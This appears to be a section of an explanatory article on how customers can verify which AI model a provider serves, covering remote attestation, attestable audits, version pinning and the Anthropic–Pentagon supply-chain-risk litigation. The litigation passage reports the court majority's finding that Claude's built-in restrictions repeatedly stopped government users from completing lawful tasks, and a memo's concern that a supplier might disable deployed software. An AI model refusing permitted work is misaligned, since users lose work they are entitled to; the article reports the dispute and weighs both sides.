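Remote attestation avoids having to infer the model from its answers. The distant server instead sends a signed report of which software it is running. Apple uses this in Private Cloud Compute, a service it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The main steps are:

1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash (a code that reveals alterations) of each piece of software.
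2. A protected part of the processor signs the hashes with a key that other software can't extract.
3. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the hashes in a public log of Apple's server software. Apple can add entries to the log but can't quietly remove or edit old ones.
4. If the hashes are in the log, the phone encrypts the request for that server. If they aren't, the phone doesn't send the request.

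Apple also publishes copies of the server software and has offered up to $1 million for finding serious flaws in it. If Apple installed a version that secretly kept people's requests, it would have to list that version where researchers could examine it, because phones won't use an unlisted version.

Apple built this system to protect privacy, but a similar one could alert a record maker when a model changes. The signed report would have to cover the model's weights, the filters and the AI company's standing instructions as well as the operating system. The inbox tool would store the hashes from September and stop sending messages if the server reported different ones. The AI company wouldn't have to reveal its weights, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

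The slowdown seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without this protection. The protected version produced about 3% less text per second when handling 64 requests at once, and 15% less when handling one. They consider this protection the most robust defense against substitution, but think it will be hard to get providers to offer it.

It also requires trust in whoever makes the chips. Cai and colleagues note that this replaces trust in the provider's honesty. Apple makes both the servers and the phones, so an iPhone owner must still trust Apple to have built the chips as it describes. Attackers with physical access to the machine are another danger. In 2024, researchers showed that a doctored memory module could defeat AMD's version of this protection, in an attack called BadRAM. The company a customer wants to check often has that access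 because it owns the building where the servers are.

### Tying a test result to a model

A matching hash proves that the server is running the same software as in September, but not that the software gives good advice. If September's model didn't tell patients to call the clinic when it should have, the hash would still match, and patients would still be getting that model.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using the same kind of hardware to connect test results to a particular model. The developer would load its model into a protected machine and an auditor would load the test, without either having to show the other its files. The machine would run the test and sign a record containing the score and hashes of the model and the test. A hospital's software could then check that the live service was running the tested model.

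This would solve a persistent problem in the certification of health records software, where nobody could easily tell whether a hospital was running the version that had passed. It would also let auditors keep their questions secret. But the signed score is only as informative as the test, and a model could pass a medical exam and still write poor replies to dizzy patients.

Strict checking can also cause outages. If the AI company urgently fixes a security flaw, the hashes change, and the inbox tool stops working in every hospital until someone approves the new version. An outage is tolerable for a tool that drafts replies, because doctors can write their own for a day, but it would be more serious for a system that warns of sepsis.

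### Fixed versions and contract terms

Version pinning is much simpler than attestation. The customer requests a dated version of the model instead of whichever version is current. In 2023, OpenAI switched companies that requested "gpt-4" from the March version to the June version, while companies that requested "gpt-4-0314" kept the March version until OpenAI retired it.

Pinning gives the record maker time to test the next version before patients see it. The length of the retirement notice determines how much time it has. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is long enough to generate new drafts for 200 sample messages and have clinicians judge them, but it could be too short if the new model fails and the record maker has to find another.

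Customers have only the provider's word that a dated name refers to the same model, and the name may not cover everything that affects the answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary operations can change what answers under a name, even when the provider considers the model unchanged. For example, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One of them sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting. A customer who had pinned the version could still have received the worse answers.

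Besides naming the version, the record maker's contract could therefore require the AI company to give notice before changing its filters, standing instructions or quantization, and to promptly report any fault that affects answers. It could also let the record maker keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. Each answer could carry a version number so that a hospital could later find the drafts from a faulty version.

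An auditor could check for such terms simply by reading the contract. A small record maker may lack the leverage to get them, though.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Even the US military has struggled to get the terms it wants. In July 2025, the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, the company refused to replace those limits with permission for all lawful uses. The department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

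The department worried mainly about control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an official's memo cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights." It also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. The official wrote that this raised the concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

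Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote "kill switch." A federal court in California accepted this in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), finding it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach its models once they were running in a national security system. The company couldn't directly see how the department used Claude, and could enforce its usage policy only through the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, and it set aside the designation made under one of the laws.

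The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the other law, which dates from 2018 and defines risk more broadly. In April it declined to suspend that designation and told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to the order's text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

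The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person doesn't need a bad motive. It noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic decides how Claude behaves whenever it trains a new version. The majority reasoned that the military needs those new versions because it can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber."

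Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the law, "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage," and she thought the word required intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that the law was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

The majority is right about new versions, and its point applies to hospitals too. A customer can keep using one version of a model for a while, but eventually has to accept whatever the developer trains next. Whether that makes a developer a security threat is less clear, because every developer shapes its models through training. The majority's reasoning could apply to any supplier that openly limits what its model will do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the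 ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

The department's supporters reply that the military can't plan around a tool that may refuse a lawful order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which the California court agreed the department could do. It is a weaker reason for the designation, which also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

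The ruling concerns federal purchasing, so it gives a hospital no right to hear about changes to a model. It also may not be final. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.
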